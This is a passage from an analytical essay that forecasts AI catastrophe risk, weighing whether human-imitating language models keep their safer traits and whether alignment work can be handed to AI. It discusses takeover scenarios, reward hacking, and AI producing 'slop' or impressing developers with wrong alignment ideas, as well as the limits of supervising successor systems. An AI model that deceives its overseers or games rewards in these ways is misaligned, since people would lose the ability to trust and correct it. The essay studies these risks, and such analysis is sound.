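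Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that in November 2026 Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis in that example. The proof first ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and Anthropic used Claude to cut it to 76,000. So a solution did exist, but finding it took the help of a language model. If a simple algorithm for intelligence exists, a language model might help find that too.

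Another reader saw no reason to expect a much better method within five or ten years, because neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't uncovered the brain's algorithm. A second reader replied that computing power had only recently become cheap enough to search for such a method. The second reader estimated that a training run with as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime, very roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 five years later, so many more people could experiment at that scale. But the second reader thought this reasoning alone shouldn't raise the chance of human-level AI within ten years above about 25%. Alexander's rule gives a 53% chance of an advance as big as the language model over the same period, though such an advance need not produce human-level AI.

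### Losing the features without a new method

Many others share Byrnes's doubt that today's method is enough. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in 2025, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. But the question covered only scaling, and the survey came before the advances of 2026. A respondent could doubt that larger models are enough to reach it and still expect language models with better memory to do so.

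Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish these two possibilities in *From AGI to ASI* (2026). They report a "relatively broad consensus" that the current method won't reach human level. They think it lacks, among other things, much longer working memory, continual learning, and reliable decisions in interactive environments, and they call such additions evolutions of the method. They reserve the term paradigm shift for more dramatic changes, such as a completely new architecture or pretraining by reinforcement learning. They consider these shifts nearly impossible to predict but, like Alexander, expect them to come when the current method reaches its limits.

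The November essay *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) lists a change of method as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. The others are larger models, better coordination among many agents, and AI that improves AI. Those three need no new method, but the favourable features might still not survive them. The essay classes continual learning as an evolution of today's method, yet a language model that learned on the job for months could lose much of what it got from imitating people.

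Reinforcement learning could also weaken the features gradually. Genewein and colleagues say that the later stages of training, often built on artificial reinforcement learning tasks and carefully chosen data, have started to use as much computing power as pretraining, or more. That doesn't necessarily mean they change the models as much. In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel held a discussion with three AI researchers, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. According to a Chinese report of it by the journalist Zhang Yaqi, *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?"), one of them, Charlie O'Neill, said that reinforcement learning changes a model's parameters very little. Another, Beren Millidge, said that training on artificial examples of reasoning already takes a model about 80% of the way to its final state before reinforcement learning begins.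 These claims support Byrnes's view that reward training is still light, even though it uses increasing amounts of computing power.

The formula can easily include a partial loss of the features. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the first dangerous systems resemble today's language models, with a risk of 10%. There is a 30% chance that they are language models which heavy reward training or continual learning has changed a great deal, with a risk of 35%. The remaining 20% is for a completely new method, with a risk of 60%. The overall risk is then

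0.5 × 10% + 0.3 × 35% + 0.2 × 60% = 27.5%

Someone who asked only whether the method would be replaced might put w at 0.8 and get 20%. In this example, that estimate misses over a quarter of the risk because it leaves out change within the existing method. To estimate w, forecasters should track how much of a model's behaviour comes from reward, as well as the prospects of rival designs.

### What forecasts about timing imply

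Most forecasters predict when AI will reach some level of ability, and say less about how it will work. These forecasts still affect w, because a new method has less time to arrive if language models become dangerous soon.

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) describes a November debate between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. Erdil put the chance that AI improving AI would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, while Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel forecasts superintelligence by 2030.

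The next table combines dates like these with Alexander's rule for language models. It assumes that any new method would lose all the favourable features, and that the risk is 10% with those features and 60% without them. The last two columns add a five-year delay between a method's invention and a dangerous system, the time it took to get from the transformer to ChatGPT.

| Language models become dangerous in | Chance of a new method first | Overall risk | Chance with a five-year delay | Overall risk |
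|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 18% | 19% | 0% | 10% |
| 2030 | 31% | 25% | 0% | 10% |
| 2040 | 61% | 40% | 50% | 35% |

So a possible change of method should concern someone with Erdil's median date more than someone who expects dangerous systems next year. A later date also gives researchers more time to make every kind of system safer, an effect the table leaves out.

The zeros depend on the delay and on the assumption that nobody has already found the method. Alexander thinks the delay would be shorter next time, because most of those five years went into scaling up and companies now have the computing power. Byrnes expects almost no delay. The table may also overstate the danger, since some new methods would still use human text. If only half of the new methods lost the features, the extra risk above 10% would be half as large.

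Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how much it matters that current AI systems are mostly nice. This is partly a disagreement about w, because the good behaviour of today's models is better evidence about future systems if those systems get their behaviour in the same way.

### The progress of 2026

Language models have improved so much in 2026 that some older forecasts need revising. Genewein and colleagues mention AI systems that proved a result about how solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can break down, translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. The last is also direct evidence about danger, since attackers could use such flaws.

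This progress should raise w because it means language-model systems could become dangerous sooner and gives companies less reason to look for a new method. Paul Christiano, who argued with Wheaton about whether pretraining leaves a goal behind, now thinks there is a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government will arrive within a year if nobody slows down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Under Alexander's rule, a new method has only a 10% chance of arriving in a year.

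But the same progress could make the current method obsolete sooner if language models help invent its replacement. O'Neill worried in September that better AI might need a new basic technique that today's systems can't discover, and that progress would then stop. His example of such a leap was the change from trying to solve intelligence through games to predicting the next token in huge amounts of text. He credits that change to human intuition rather than to optimising for a known target. It also happened to make AI more human, so a new method won't necessarily be less safe than the one before it.

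AI may advance a lot even without O'Neill's leap. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who took part in the same discussion, said that within three to four years AI might surpass the best human experts at all work done on a computer.

Byrnes admitted in February 2026 that he would probably have been surprised by how much language models could already do. He no longer says they will plateau, and now compares them to chess engines, which keep getting better at chess without getting better at everything. He still doubts that language models can keep building new concepts on top of one another, an ability that proving an existing conjecture may not require.

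However, w depends on whether language models become dangerous, which may not require open-ended invention. Byrnes thought language models wouldn't be able to wipe people out and run the world by themselves, but when his interviewer pressed him on what taking over the world requires, he said he didn't know. His doubts about language models therefore justify a much lower w only if a catastrophe requires open-ended invention. That seems less likely to me than it did a year ago, mainly because models now do so much with the concepts people have already supplied.

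### If language models come first and help

Even if language-model systems become powerful first and turn out to be well aligned, somebody may still build successors with a new method, and those successors could lack the favourable features. Optimists reply that by then people would have capable AI systems to help design or align the successors.

We can add this second step to the formula. Let c be the chance that the successors cause a catastrophe despite the help. If language models come first, the total risk over both steps is

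a + (1 − a)·c

If a is 10%, the total risk is 14.5% when c is 5% and 28% when c is 20%. If the help is useless, c could be as high as 60%, the risk from a new method without any help. The total is then 64%, slightly worse than if the new method had come first, because the world has to survive both kinds of system. Aligned language models would then only have postponed the problem, unless they helped people decide not to build the successors.

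The second step also makes forecasts count for less. With c at 20% and b still at 60%, lowering w from 0.8 to 0.5 raises the total risk from about 34% to 44%. That increase is about 10 points, compared with 15 when we ignored the successors.

Helpers will probably be available if language models invent the new method, because the models will presumably have reached the level of human AI researchers by then. Their developers could have many copies study the method while it was still weak. Helpers are less likely to be available if a small group of people finds the method earlier, as Byrnes expects, because the language models of the time may not be good enough.

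Christiano's hopes also depend on help from AI, even for superintelligence that descends from language models. According to Patel, Christiano expects better grading and fixes for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward, to be useful for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and he hopes AI systems will find the solution while rapidly improving one another. So a researcher who helped develop the current method doesn't assume that its favourable features are enough.

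### Can people hand the work over?

Two alignment researchers argued online about whether people could trust AI with this work. One, a sceptic, was certain that the training method would change before superintelligence. The change might come before or after AI took over most research, but the sceptic thought people shouldn't hand over the whole problem in either case, because AI tends to produce "slop", work that looks fine on a quick review but isn't. For example, an AI might propose an alignment technique that works well on language models but fails on the system that comes next, and a reviewer who understood only language models would approve it.

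The other researcher thought AI might replace human researchers before any new method appeared. People then wouldn't need to check whether each piece of alignment research would still apply to later systems. They could test the AI's judgement and honesty on other work and, if it did well enough, let it decide what to do, much as a board hires a chief executive without being able to do the job. This researcher thought that, with a great deal of careful work, existing techniques could reduce the risk of handing over to a superintelligence to perhaps 25%, and possibly much lower.

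The other researcher asked whether handing the work to aliens, or to another group of people, would be just as fatal. The sceptic answered that aliens would get us killed through slop, and that the outcome with people would depend on the details. Either way, we would need to know that the helpers' work was sound and that any more powerful agents they built would stay aligned. The sceptic considers these two requirements the core of the alignment problem, so anyone who could hand over the work safely would already have solved the hard part.

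If language models behave well because they copy people, they may be more like another group of people than like aliens, which would make it less reckless to hand work to them. But people with good intentions also produce alignment plans that don't work, so imitation might give the models good motives without making them right about an unfamiliar kind of mind.

The researcher who favoured handing over also suggested that developers could choose to keep using deep learning even if another method was more competitive, so that today's safety tools continued to apply. This would keep w high. The sceptic agreed that someone could try it but thought it very unlikely that developers would turn down every chance to switch. The suggestion would need an agreement among competitors, which would be extremely difficult to enforce if Byrnes is right about how little computing power a new method needs.

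### Byrnes's doubts about AI help

Byrnes welcomes help from language models but expects them to remain tools, like search engines or programming libraries, rather than become independent researchers. The proofs of 2026 make this harder to believe for mathematics. They are weaker evidence about alignment research, because a computer can check a proof in Lean, but nothing comparable can check a plan for aligning a system that doesn't exist yet.

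He is more pessimistic about help from the new systems. He thinks that by the time they were good enough at research to contribute to alignment, turning them into a superintelligence would take only a little more trial and error. Aligning it would still require difficult new ideas and foreseeing problems nobody had met. Misaligned systems might also focus on impressing their developers, and there is plenty of evidence that wrong ideas about alignment can impress people.

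Language models would also have difficulty supervising the new systems. If the systems kept learning, a weaker judge would lack the knowledge behind their decisions, and tests would soon be out of date. There could also be very many of them, thinking much faster than their supervisors. He thinks developers could slow things down only if one group had a large lead and kept its algorithm secret, and that even this would gain only months.

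A reader replying to *Foom & Doom 1* objected that Christiano's older arguments for gradual progress apply to any method, including one unrelated to language models. New technologies usually work badly before they work well. Language models could study a poor early version of a brain-like system, and supervisors could practise on it.

Byrnes answers that progress would be gradual only if some bottleneck let the new systems do impressive work but kept them short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of research. He can't think of one. This is a fair challenge, but it is limited evidence that no bottleneck exists. Developers of language models have run into many that were hard to foresee, and nobody has yet built a brain-like system in which to look for them.

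If Byrnes is right about the speed, most of the useful help would have to come before the new method looked important. Language models could start helping now, for instance by searching for a reward function that would make a brain-like system care about people. But anyone using them for this would still need a way to tell whether a convincing solution was correct.
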